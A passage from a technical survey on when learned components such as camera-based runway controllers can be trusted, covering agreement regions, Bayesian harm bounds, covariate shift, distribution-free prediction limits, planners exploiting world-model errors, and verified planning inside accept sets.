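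If the target is known to come from a limited class, a finite set of examples can settle its answers on infinitely many inputs. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and switch among a fixed number of states. If the target is an automaton with at most 10 states, its answers on all strings of up to 18 symbols determine its answer on every longer string.

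The same paper shows that a learner can be right without being able to prove it. Suppose the target function is either 0 at every positive whole number, or 1 at a single number and 0 at all the others. After seeing zeros at 1 to 1,000, a learner that always guesses zero may well have the right function, but every number above 1,000 remains outside the agreement region.

### Weighing the functions by plausibility

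The agreement region depends equally on every function that fits the data, however far-fetched. A Bayesian version gives each theory of the world a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. An input is then inside the support if the theories that are still plausible make the same prediction for it, or at least all imply that harm is unlikely.

Bengio and colleagues prove bounds for this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). If the true theory i* has prior probability P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ·P(i*). The proof uses the inverse of that posterior, whose expected value never rises as data arrive. A non-negative quantity with this property ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ.

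It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every input x,

*P(harm at x) ≤ max over i of P(i | data)·P(harm at x | theory i) / (δ·P(i*)).*

If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, the denominator is 1/2,000. A theory with a posterior of one in a million that predicts certain harm then raises the bound only to 0.2%. One can also choose a threshold α below 1/2,000 and keep every theory whose posterior is at least α. The true theory is very probably among them, in which case the real probability of harm is at most the highest that any of them predicts.

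In the runway example, suppose the network's estimate is reliable in snow under one theory, while snowbanks cause errors under another. Snow-free data are equally probable under both, so the ratio of the theories' probabilities keeps its prior value. The data therefore don't rule out the second theory, and a monitor that uses it will reject the snowy picture. The monitor can do this only if someone included that theory in the set it considers.

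The bound also requires a lower limit on P(i*), the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If the prior is spread evenly over a million theories, P(i*) is one in a million, and a theory with a posterior of only one in ten million can make the bound useless.

### The data cannot confirm the class

All these guarantees assume that F contains the target, but training data can't establish that. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that infinitely many processes agree on a finite training window to any given tolerance and differ arbitrarily outside it. In its example, a polynomial of degree 15 matches a sine wave to within a millionth between −π and π, but at 3π the wave is 0 and the polynomial is about −81. The paper also proves that when noise dominates, no test on data from the window can distinguish the processes.

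The same problem arises with the three stopping distances. Adding a function of speed to a function of surface gives 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 metres for fast landings on wet runways, whereas multiplying the two functions gives 300 × 400 / 200 = 600 metres. Both classes of model fit the training data perfectly, and within each class the data settle the answer.

Training data can rule out a class of functions. If two training inputs are 0.1 apart and their labels differ by 0.5, the target is not in the class of functions with slope at most 2. Passing this check does little to confirm the slope limit, because the target may be steeper between the training inputs.

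Dong and Ma's bound survives if the target is only close to the class. Let ε_F be the mean squared error of some function in F, averaged equally over training and deployment. Every f in F then satisfies

*error in deployment ≤ (8τ + 4)·ε_F + 4τ·(error in training),*

where both errors are mean squared errors. With τ = 3, the multipliers are 28 and 12. But ε_F depends partly on deployment inputs, so training data alone cannot measure it.

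Knowledge from outside the training set better justifies the choice of class. Under constant friction, stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by a quantity that depends on the surface, which is a reason to model it as a product of a speed term and a surface term. Engineers rarely have such a formula for camera images, but they know some of the rules by which a scene becomes an image, such as how a nearer object hides a farther one.

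Every definition of support needs an assumption before it can bound error, and the agreement region makes that assumption explicit. But assumptions differ in how badly they fail. If we assume that the slopes of the model and the target are both at most 2, but the target's slope reaches 3, the error at a distance of 0.025 from a training input is at most 0.125 instead of 0.1. If we mistake the sine wave for a polynomial, the error at 3π is 81. A slope limit used close to the data is therefore much safer than a formula used far from it.

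### Computing the region for neural networks

Checking whether an input lies in the slope-limited region takes one pass through the training set, and checking the affine region means solving a linear program. The check is much harder for neural networks.

A network with one hidden layer and enough units can match any finite list of labels, including an arbitrary extra label at x. So if F contains networks of every size, S contains only the training inputs. To get a larger S, engineers have to limit the size of the networks or their weights.

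Even then, deciding whether x is in S means checking whether two networks within the limits fit all the training data and differ by more than ε at x. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that deciding whether a network of just three units can fit a given training set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For some richer classes, no algorithm exists. Yang and colleagues prove that if no program can decide whether two descriptions in a class define the same function, then no program can compute, from the target's allowed complexity, how much data would be enough to determine the target. This holds whenever a program can generate the order in which the data are collected.

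In practice, engineers train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. If two networks fit the data but disagree at x, then x is outside S. But x may still be outside S when all the networks agree, because their shared training procedure may favour the same answer there. For example, networks that have all learned to ignore snow would agree on the snowy runway picture and all be wrong.

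## What being inside the support allows one to prove

The claim that a network is accurate inside an accept set S can mean three things. An average bound limits the error rate on accepted inputs when conditions are the same as in training. A shift bound limits the error rate when conditions have changed, and a pointwise bound covers every single input in S. The same S can support one of these claims without supporting the others. (An "error" here means an estimate that is off by more than the tolerance ε.)

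### An average over familiar inputs

Suppose engineers fix the network and S, then test the network on 3,000 new labelled images that S accepts and find no errors. If the network's true error rate on accepted images were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)^3,000, which is below 5% once q exceeds about 0.1%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%. Finding no errors in n images gives a limit of about 3/n. Five errors in 3,000 images would give a limit of 0.35%.

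This calculation works for any network, any S and any number of dimensions, and it needs no assumption about the target. But the images must be independent, and successive frames from one flight are not. The engineers also can't reuse images from training the network or calibrating the threshold of S. Establishing a low limit on the error rate takes a lot of data. A limit of one in a million, for example, requires three million images without an error. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for the runway controller, which processes 320 images in a 16-second run and would make an average of 0.32 errors per run.

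The average bound also assumes that accepted inputs have the same distribution in deployment as in training. S can help by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. If it rejects every snowy image, for example, the images it still accepts may look like the training data. But S doesn't control how often each kind of accepted image appears. Suppose 2% of the accepted training images show dusk, and the network errs on 4% of those and on no others. Its error rate is then 0.08%. At an airport where 40% of the accepted images show dusk, the error rate is 1.6%, even though S works as intended.

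### An average over shifted inputs

The density ratio ρ(x) is how many times more probable the input x is in deployment than in training. In the example, it is 40/2 = 20 for dusk images and 60/98, or about 0.6, for the rest. The deployment error rate is the training average of the errors, with each error weighted by ρ(x). If ρ(x) is at most B everywhere in S, then

*error rate in deployment ≤ B × error rate in training.*

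With B = 20, the limit is 20 × 0.08% = 1.6%. The actual rate reaches this limit because all the errors occur at dusk.

The bound requires the correct label for a given input to stay the same between training and test, an assumption known as covariate shift. If a mechanic remounts the camera slightly to the left, the same picture corresponds to a different position, and no density ratio can correct for that change.

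Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, also study a weaker condition, which limits only the mean of ρ² over the training distribution. If that mean is V², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

*error rate in deployment ≤ √(V² × error rate in training).*

If the density ratio is at most B, then V² is also at most B, but V² can be finite even when the ratio has no upper limit.

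Sharing a topological support is not enough for training and deployment. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and in deployment the mean of every coordinate is 0.1 higher. Both supports are the whole space. Someone who sees only one coordinate can guess whether an input comes from training or deployment with at most 52% accuracy, but someone who sees the sum of all the coordinates can do so with 94% accuracy. Each coordinate multiplies V² by e^0.01, or about 1.01, so all 1,000 together multiply it by e^10, or about 22,000.

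| Error rate in training | Cauchy–Schwarz bound | Worst possible rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | above 100% | 53% |
| 10^−6 | 15% | 5.6% |
| 10^−9 | 0.47% | 0.23% |

The last column shows that the bound can be reached. This happens when the network errs on exactly the inputs whose coordinates have an unusually high sum, which are rare in training but common in deployment.

An accept set can bound the density ratio, but the bound may be too large to be useful. In the Gaussian example, the level set that contains 95% of training draws is a ball, and the ratio within it reaches about 10^43. If engineers knew both distributions, they could accept only inputs where the ratio is at most 9. This accept set would keep 99% of training inputs but only 19% of deployment inputs.

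Another option is to weight each held-out error by its density ratio. Ma and colleagues point out that this removes the bias but increases the variance. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted inputs give about as much information as n/V² ordinary ones. With V² = 22,000, the 3,000 held-out images would give less information than one ordinary image.

### Overlap in many dimensions

The Gaussian example is an instance of a general result from medical and social statistics. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) is about studies that compare treated with untreated people. Such studies often assume strict overlap, meaning that the probability of treatment, given everything recorded about a person, is between η and 1 − η. If the two groups are the same size and η = 10%, the density ratio between them is always between 1/9 and 9.

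D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how far apart the two groups' means can be. For p recorded variables, the average difference per variable is at most

*√(largest variance in any direction) × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p*

when the groups are equal in size. For independent variables with variance 1 and η = 10%, the limit is 0.84 with 10 variables but only 0.084 with 1,000. A shift of 0.1 in each of 1,000 such variables is therefore incompatible with this degree of overlap, whatever the shape of the distributions. For Gaussians the assumption is even stricter, because any shift at all makes the density ratio unbounded.

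Strongly correlated variables are the exception. If every pair of the 1,000 variables has a correlation of 0.5, the largest variance is about 500 and the limit rises to 1.9. In the Gaussian example, the same correlation reduces V² from 22,000 to 1.02, because the coordinates often rise together in training too. The pixels of a photograph also brighten and darken together, so a change in overall brightness may do much less harm than an equally large change in an unfamiliar pattern.

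*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the result as a tension between two assumptions. Recording more about each person makes it more plausible that the study accounts for every relevant difference between the groups, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, which makes overlap less plausible. A similar tension arises with learned components, because adding sensors makes it more plausible that the input determines the correct label but also creates more ways for deployment to differ from training.

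Unlabelled deployment inputs can reveal a lack of overlap. Suppose a classifier labels 99.9% of accepted deployment images as deployment, but only 0.1% of accepted training images. The density ratio must then be at least 999 somewhere in S. Failure to separate the two groups does not establish overlap, because the classifier may be poor.

An assumption about the target can limit the error where overlap fails. If the target and the model are both affine in the Gaussian example, the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most 12, while for arbitrary errors it can grow without limit. The bound of 12 is Dong and Ma's τ for affine functions, and it is small because two affine functions can't differ only in a low-probability region.

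### A bound at every point

A bound on average error can hold even if the model is always wrong for one group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

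Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that data alone can't rule this out. They consider any procedure that takes n independent labelled examples and returns a set of labels for each input x. For every possible joint distribution of inputs and labels, the set must contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every x. They show that such a procedure returns label sets of unlimited length arbitrarily close to any non-atom. A non-atom is a point of the topological support where the probability of a surrounding ball shrinks to zero as its radius does. Barber and colleagues restate the result as an infinite expected length at almost all non-atomic inputs.

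This is because finite data leave gaps. A ball around x can be so small that only one input in a billion falls inside it. A training set of 3,000 images almost certainly contains no inputs from that ball, so the data look the same whatever the labels there are. To be valid for every distribution, the procedure must therefore include each possible label at x with a probability of about 1 − α. If the labels can be any number, the set it returns has infinite expected length. If they are positions across 20 metres of runway and α is 5%, the expected length is about 19 metres. A program could match that without any data by returning all 20 metres 95% of the time and nothing otherwise.

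The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur, because engineers can collect several labels for each. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) treats such discrete inputs as the opposite extreme from continuous ones. The runway camera's images are technically discrete, but hardly any will recur.

Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require only that a procedure succeed with probability at least 1 − α on average over every subset of inputs that has probability at least δ. If α is 5% and δ is 10%, a trivial way to meet this requirement is to keep the overall failure rate at or below 0.5%, because a procedure that fails on more than 5% of a subset containing at least 10% of the inputs fails on more than 0.5% of all inputs. They prove that when no single input has positive probability, no procedure that meets the requirement for every distribution can do essentially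 better than this trivial method, as measured by average interval length.

How much the trivial method widens the intervals depends on the distribution of errors. If the errors are Gaussian, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the intervals only 43% longer, but if rare errors are huge, it can make the intervals too long to be useful. The same arithmetic shows that a bound on the average error rate guarantees little about small groups. If the error rate on accepted inputs is 0.1%, it is at most 1% in any group that makes up a tenth of those inputs, but the network could be wrong every time in a group that makes up a thousandth.

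A guarantee for a short list of groups is easier to obtain. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into cells and calibrate each cell separately. This works because every cell with positive probability eventually contains repeated observations. For example, an engineer could check 3,000 images each for day, dusk and night. But somebody has to choose the groups in advance, and in high dimensions a fine grid again has too many cells.

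Barber and colleagues also consider richer collections of groups, such as all balls that contain at least a share δ of the inputs. They show that with n examples in at least 2n + 1 dimensions, a procedure that is valid for all exchangeable data can again do no better than the trivial method. For photographs with 150,528 values, this rules out any gain with up to about 75,000 examples. Useful intervals become possible when the collection's VC dimension, which is d + 1 for balls in d dimensions, is well below δn/(log n)². For the runway camera's 128 pixels and δ = 10%, that requires more than about 190,000 examples, ignoring constants.

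### What restores a pointwise bound

A guarantee at a particular input also requires an assumption that connects that input to its neighbours or to inputs farther away. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) obtains guarantees at arbitrary inputs by assuming a class of functions and bounding the learned function's error at each input. The slope limit and the agreement region work in the same way. Lei and Wasserman show that smoothness can also help without a known slope limit, but their result holds only as the number of examples tends to infinity.

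A slope limit can turn an average bound into a pointwise one. Suppose the error changes by at most K per unit of distance. If it exceeds ε at some x, it exceeds ε/2 everywhere within ε/(2K) of x. If the ball of that radius around every x contains more than 0.1% of the accepted inputs, and held-out tests show that errors above ε/2 occur on at most 0.1% of them, then the error cannot exceed ε at any x.

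Whether held-out inputs can rule out a bad ball depends on the dimension. If the inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1, a ball of radius 0.1 away from the edges contains about 3% of them, so a few hundred held-out inputs may be enough. In a 10-dimensional cube of side 1, a ball of the same radius contains about 3 × 10^−10 of the inputs, and ruling out a bad one would take about ten billion held-out inputs.

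### When a planner chooses the input

A pointwise bound holds for every input in S, no matter how it was chosen. The other two bounds depend on the distribution of inputs, which can be changed by an adversary or by a planner, a program that searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. If the model errs on one in a million accepted inputs, a search over ten million random candidates will encounter about ten errors. If one of those errors makes a bad candidate look excellent, the planner is likely to choose that candidate.

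The shift bound still applies to a random search. The model can be wrong on the best of N candidates only if it is wrong on at least one of the N, so choosing the best multiplies the error rate by at most N. With 9,000 candidates and an error rate of one in a million, the model is wrong on the chosen input with a probability of at most 0.9%. With ten million candidates, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Most planners don't search at random. They draw new candidates near the best earlier ones or follow the model's gradient, and N no longer limits the density ratio. Adversaries search in similar ways, as Gilmer and colleagues did on their spheres.

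In experiments with learned world models, planners have exploited such errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested models that predict the features of future camera images from planned actions. One planner, the cross-entropy method, draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. On the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds but in only 39% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at round 20, only 44% did.

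In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

Membership tests did little to identify the failing plans. Tian and colleagues measured the distance from each plan's predicted final state to the nearest training data. As a predictor of failure, this distance had an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The planner had searched for predicted states that looked like the goal, so the predicted final state resembled the training data whether or not the plan worked.

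Keeping every action within its training range, which amounts to using a box as the accept set, raised success on Wall to 52% but slightly lowered it on Cube. Without this limit, only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

Wrong position labels caused much of the trouble on Wall. The agent moved twice as far in the recorded images as in the recorded positions. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%. An accept set based only on inputs could not have revealed this error.

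More data from the states that a planner visits may not be enough either. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that follows the model's gradient. Its plans looked much better in the model than in the simulator. They retrained the model on the planner's action sequences, with outcomes from the simulator. The success rate rose from 68% to 88% on one of three tasks and stayed the same on the other two. Training on slightly perturbed inputs worked better on all three, which suggests that the model's sensitivity to small changes mattered more than the coverage of its training data.

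On a maze task, Agrawal and colleagues saw almost no such gap for the cross-entropy method. Tian and colleagues also found that this planner still solved every maze problem it had solved before, so the apparent contradiction between the two papers may come from the difference in tasks. A planner's robustness seems to depend on the model and the task as well as on the search method.

Some planners limit the search instead of improving the model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) treats intermediate states as variables to optimise, but blocks the gradient through the model's state inputs so that the search can't exploit misleading directions there. Tian and colleagues add a penalty when a small network can't recover the sum of the planned actions from the predicted states. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

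*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that no imperfect model is entirely safe from exploitation. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that is actually better. It proves that, with finitely many states and actions and policies that may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good, either in the model or in reality. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss from a wrong ranking is or whether a planner will find the error. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which exploitation can't occur when small losses are tolerated.

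Short horizons also seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that looks only a few steps ahead and replans after every action. When the task was to swing a two-link pendulum upright, predicted and actual returns differed little over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper attributes the small difference to the short horizon and frequent replanning, but reports this comparison for only one task.

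## Guarantees that have been built on a definition of support

One way to stop a planner from exploiting a learned model's errors is to restrict its search to an accept set on which the model's error has a known bound. The real system must also stay inside that set while it carries out the plan, which is harder to ensure because no system follows a plan exactly.

### Planning inside balls around the data

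*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) meets both requirements for simulated robots. A neural network learns to predict a robot's next state from its current state and a control command. The engineers discard the training pairs with unusually large errors, and S contains every pair of state and command within a distance r of a remaining training pair. A program tests membership by finding the nearest of these training pairs.

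The slope bound then gives one error limit for the whole of S:

*ε = L·b + e.*

Here L limits how fast the network's error changes, b is the largest distance from a point of S to its nearest training pair, and e is the largest training error. In Knuth and colleagues' one-dimensional illustration, L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, so ε is 0.186.

To keep the robot inside S, the planner uses only pairs within r − ε of a training pair, so a robot that ends up to ε away from such a pair is still within r of the data. This requires r to be larger than ε, which is possible when L is below 1 and r exceeds e/(1 − L).

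The errors of successive steps could still add up. To prevent this, the planner accepts a step only if the network predicts that, from any state within ε of the planned one, some command would return the robot to the plan in a single step. The network's prediction is off by at most ε, so the robot lands within ε of the next planned state, and the same argument applies to every later step. If no obstacle is within ε of the plan, the robot cannot collide.

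The margin that Knuth and colleagues define seems slightly too small. The correcting command differs from the planned one, so the state-command pair can move by more than ε even when the state stays within ε. A wider margin that includes the change in the command would fix this.

Returning to the plan in one step also requires at least as many independent commands as state variables. The aircraft on the runway has two state variables and only one command, the steering angle, so this method does not apply to it.

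Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with one that used the same kind of network but ignored S. The table gives the largest distance between the robot and its plan in any run, with corrections switched on for both planners.

| Simulated system | Numbers per input | Training points | Bound ε | Largest deviation, planning in S | Largest deviation, ignoring S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy system | 4 | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
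| Quadrotor | 12 | 9 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 14 | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The bound held in every run. The quadrotor also avoided all obstacles in 500 further plans. For the arm, the program checked for collisions only at random positions near the plan, so the arm's safety near obstacles was not proven, although none of 20 plans led to a collision.

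### If the estimated slope is too low

The proof holds only if L is at least the true slope limit. Knuth and colleagues estimate that limit from random pairs of points. They record the steepest slope in each of many batches of pairs, then fit a distribution that has an upper bound to those slopes. L is the estimated upper bound plus a safety margin, chosen so that L is high enough with 97.5% probability. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for the network itself, so the probability that all three are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%.

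That figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fitted distribution in any experiment, but this is weak evidence about slopes steeper than any in the sample.

Random pairs of points can easily miss steep slopes in many dimensions. In the quadrotor's 12-dimensional training region, two random points are typically about 2.5 apart. Suppose the error jumps by 0.5 across a distance of 0.01, a slope of 50. A typical pair with one point on each side of the jump shows a slope of only 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, just below the 0.216 that Knuth and colleagues estimated. If there were training points on both sides, the jump would show up in the training error e, but neither the slope estimate nor e would detect a jump into a small pocket without training points.

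If L is too low, so is ε. In the one-dimensional illustration, a true slope limit of 0.5 would raise ε from 0.19 to 0.30. A planner that relied on the lower figure could plan a path 0.2 from an obstacle, and the robot could hit it. The robot could also leave S, and outside S no bound applies and the corrections may do harm. When the planner ignored S, the corrections increased the quadrotor's average deviation.

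The 93% is the probability that the constants are right, not a success rate per flight. Every plan is safe if they are right, but a constant that is too low removes the guarantee from every plan that relies on it.

### From states to camera images

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extends this approach to robots that use camera images. Like Dean and colleagues, Chou and colleagues define S in terms of states instead of pixels, but they add environment parameters, such as obstacle positions, and allow for bounded sensor noise. S also excludes states where the controller or the state estimator is not known to work.

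Two errors now feed each other, because a wrong position estimate leads to a wrong command. Chou and colleagues bound them together:

*growth of tracking error ≤ −λ·(tracking error) + K·(estimation error) + disturbance.*

Tracking error is the distance between the robot and its plan, λ is the rate at which the controller reduces it, and K is how strongly estimation error affects tracking. For a simulated car, λ was 2.5, K was 3.28 and the disturbance was at most 0.05. If the estimation error stays below 0.1, a tracking error that starts below (3.28 × 0.1 + 0.05)/2.5 ≈ 0.15 stays below it. (Both errors are specially weighted distances.) A similar inequality bounds the estimation error in terms of the perception network's error. Chou and colleagues bound the network's error with an estimated slope or a sampled maximum. The planner turns the tracking and estimation bounds into a corridor around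 each candidate path and rejects the path if its corridor touches an obstacle or leaves S.

This planner's runs never left their corridors. Chou and colleagues also tested a version that computed the same corridors but could plan outside S. The last column shows how often this version's estimation error exceeded the computed bound.

| Task | Values per image | Training images | Bound exceeded when ignoring S |
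|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles | 9,216 | 250,000 | 101 of 150 runs |
| Quadrotor among obstacles | 6,912 | 140,000 | 76 of 150 runs |
| Arm holding a rubber duck | 19,200 | 62,500 | 44 of 100 runs |

In one failure, the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the frame, and the network could no longer estimate the duck's orientation.

The arm's 19,200 pixel values are the largest input of any guarantee in this section. But the images depend on only ten numbers, three for the duck's orientation and seven for the arm's joints, and S covers ranges of those ten. For the car, S covers three state variables and five obstacle positions in the images. Even in eight dimensions, 250,000 training images amount to fewer than five per axis, so the bound relies heavily on the estimated slope.

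All the images came from a simulator, and Chou and colleagues leave transfer to real cameras for future work. They also assume that the robot knows the environment parameters. Rain or low sun would need its own parameters, because a set of states alone cannot exclude such conditions.

### Staying inside for ever

Checking each step against S is not enough, because a system can be inside S and already be certain to leave it. Suppose the runway data cover positions up to 10 metres from the centreline and headings up to 10 degrees. An aircraft 9.9 metres from the centreline, heading 10 degrees outwards at 5 metres per second, is still inside S. Even if it steers back at 20 degrees, it takes about half a second to straighten and drifts another 0.2 metres, out of S. A useful accept set must therefore also exclude states from which no sequence of commands keeps the system inside S.

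Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, do this for density level sets. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove stability. Such a function gives each state a number, much like an energy, that a suitable controller can always keep from rising. Kang and colleagues replace the energy with the lowest training density that the system will have to pass through. If p(s, a) is the density of action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, this value satisfies

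*V(s, a) = min{ p(s, a), highest V(s′, a′) over all next actions a′ }.*

S contains the pairs for which V is at least c. From any of them, some sequence of actions keeps the density at c or above for ever. S is also the largest set with this property, apart from some technical conditions. (Kang and colleagues work with the negative logarithm of V.)

The paper proves with an example that looking a fixed number of steps ahead cannot replace V. A player starts at 0 on a number line and earns a point for each step to the right. In the data, half the players walk left to −10 and stay there. The others walk right to 10, where each picks one of 1,000 moves at random. Each step on the way to −10 or 10 makes up 1/22 of the data, as does staying at −10. Each random move at 10 makes up only 1/22,000.

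A planner that looks ten steps ahead and requires a density of at least 1/22 goes right, because ten steps in that direction all meet the threshold. After the first step it can't turn back, because the data for positions 1 to 9 contain only steps to the right. At position 10, no move meets the threshold. With V, the first step to the right gets a value of 1/22,000, so the planner rejects it and goes left. A planner with any longer horizon fails in the same way on some longer number line, even with the exact density and dynamics.

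How much of the original level set remains depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues computed V on a grid for a system that has two state variables and one command, and that spirals outwards when left alone. At a high density threshold, only a small region near the centre qualified when the commands in the data were random and mostly weak, but most of the dense region qualified when the data came from a controller that stabilised the system.

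That grid had about 4 million points in three dimensions and took a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per axis, a grid in six dimensions would need a trillion. For larger systems, Kang and colleagues train neural networks to approximate both the density and V, and the guarantee becomes much weaker.

Part of the analysis uses a discount factor γ below 1, which gives less weight to densities far in the future. Even if the networks make no errors, the guaranteed density after t steps is c raised to the power 1/γ^t. With c = 1% and γ = 0.99, that is about 3 in a million after 100 steps and 10^−304 after 500. Without a discount, the guaranteed density does not shrink with t for this reason, but the proof requires the system to settle after a known number of steps. Errors in V lower the guaranteed density further, by an amount that grows as c shrinks. The main result also assumes a limit on the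 density model's error at every point, which nobody can check without knowing the true density.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient with diabetes. Each planner used a model trained on a fixed dataset, and the researchers varied the threshold. The hopper often fell over when the threshold was too low and stood still when it was too high. Standing still kept it close to the data but did not complete the task. At the best threshold for each method, planning with V earned more reward on all three tasks than planning with the density alone, with the disagreement among several models, or without any limit.

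The experiment measured how often the system failed, not whether the density stayed above c, so it didn't test the theorem. Falling over is still a reasonable sign that the system has left the data, because the data contain few failures.

A density above c does not bound the model's error either, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. To predict how far real rewards can fall short of planned ones, they assume that the error is at most a constant divided by the square root of the density. Under this assumption, an input 100 times as rare may have an error ten times as large. This seems plausible for average errors, but the shuffled runway labels would violate it everywhere. The density also still depends on units, so changing the encoding can change which states the controller must avoid.

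### Verifying every image that a generator can produce

Another approach is to define S as the set of all images that a generative model can produce, and to check them all in advance. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) did this for the runway aircraft, using the four-input runway renderer described earlier as the generator. Two of the inputs describe the aircraft. The other two, called latent variables, stand for everything else, such as which part of a centreline dash is in view.

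The proof takes four steps:

1. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The result is a single network that takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels.
2. Divide the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables.
3. Use the equation of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
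4. Mark each cell beyond the runway's edge as unsafe, then each cell from which an unsafe one is reachable, and repeat until nothing changes. The cells left unmarked are safe.

This also solves the problem of staying inside over time, because the program follows the aircraft through every step. From any position on the runway and any heading within 10 degrees of straight, the possible states shrink within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stay there. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft is near the edge and pointing sharply outwards.

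In this proof, deficit is more dangerous than excess. If a real image is missing from S, the program never checks it, and no monitor rejects it during the drive. An unrealistic image in S only makes the proof harder, because the program must check it too. The reverse is true for a monitor that decides which inputs to trust, where wrongly accepting an input is dangerous and wrongly rejecting one is a nuisance.

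### Whether the generator covers the real images

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. To measure coverage, they computed the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from black to white. With this measure, they found that one generator had not learned parts of the runway markings. For the generator they chose, the worst match differed from the training image only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The controller's estimates and nine simulated drives also looked similar whether the controller received simulator images or generated ones.

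This is good evidence that the generator learned its training set, but it doesn't establish a claim about the real camera, for three reasons. The test used the training images, so new images could be farther away. Those images came from a simulator rather than the real runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day for later work. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a small difference in steering, since a network can react strongly to changes that are hard to see.

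A proof could include the last of these steps. If every real image is within a distance δ of a generated image for the same state, the verification program could check all images within δ of the generator's outputs, which would turn S from a surface into a tube. Katz and colleagues suggest this combination of generated images and noise. Testing fresh camera images could then bound the share that fall outside S, just as error-free tests bound an error rate. The proof would hold at every point of S, but the claim that the camera's images are in S would hold only on average.

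The engineers' choices also affect S. After the first verification results, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced odd artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range. They cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible latent values. Their coverage measure hardly changed, so the cut was probably harmless. But shrinking S also made the theorem easier to prove, and they could only use the coverage measure to check whether real images were lost.

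Toledo and colleagues faced the same trade-off in 2021 when they used generative models to look for a network's mistakes. A search over all pixel values mostly finds images that no camera would record. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), their method uses a model of the environment to concentrate the search on meaningful inputs, which makes the mistakes it finds more relevant. But if the environment model omits real inputs, the search misses any mistakes the network makes on them. The 2023 paper concludes that testing guided by the data distribution still cannot provide a deterministic guarantee.

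Later work has improved the verification more than the evidence of coverage. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls combining a generator with a controller the state of the art for image-based controllers, and notes that no established method describes all the images a system might meet. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a reversible density model as the generator, which needs one latent number per pixel. It verified a digit classifier on 10-by-10-pixel images, so the program had to search 100 dimensions instead of four.

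Most image generators end in a smooth, S-shaped function, which earlier verification programs could not handle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) handles such functions and reports much tighter bounds. The 2026 runway renderer by Akinwande and colleagues still has only 128 pixels and no formal link to the camera.

### Provably low confidence away from the data

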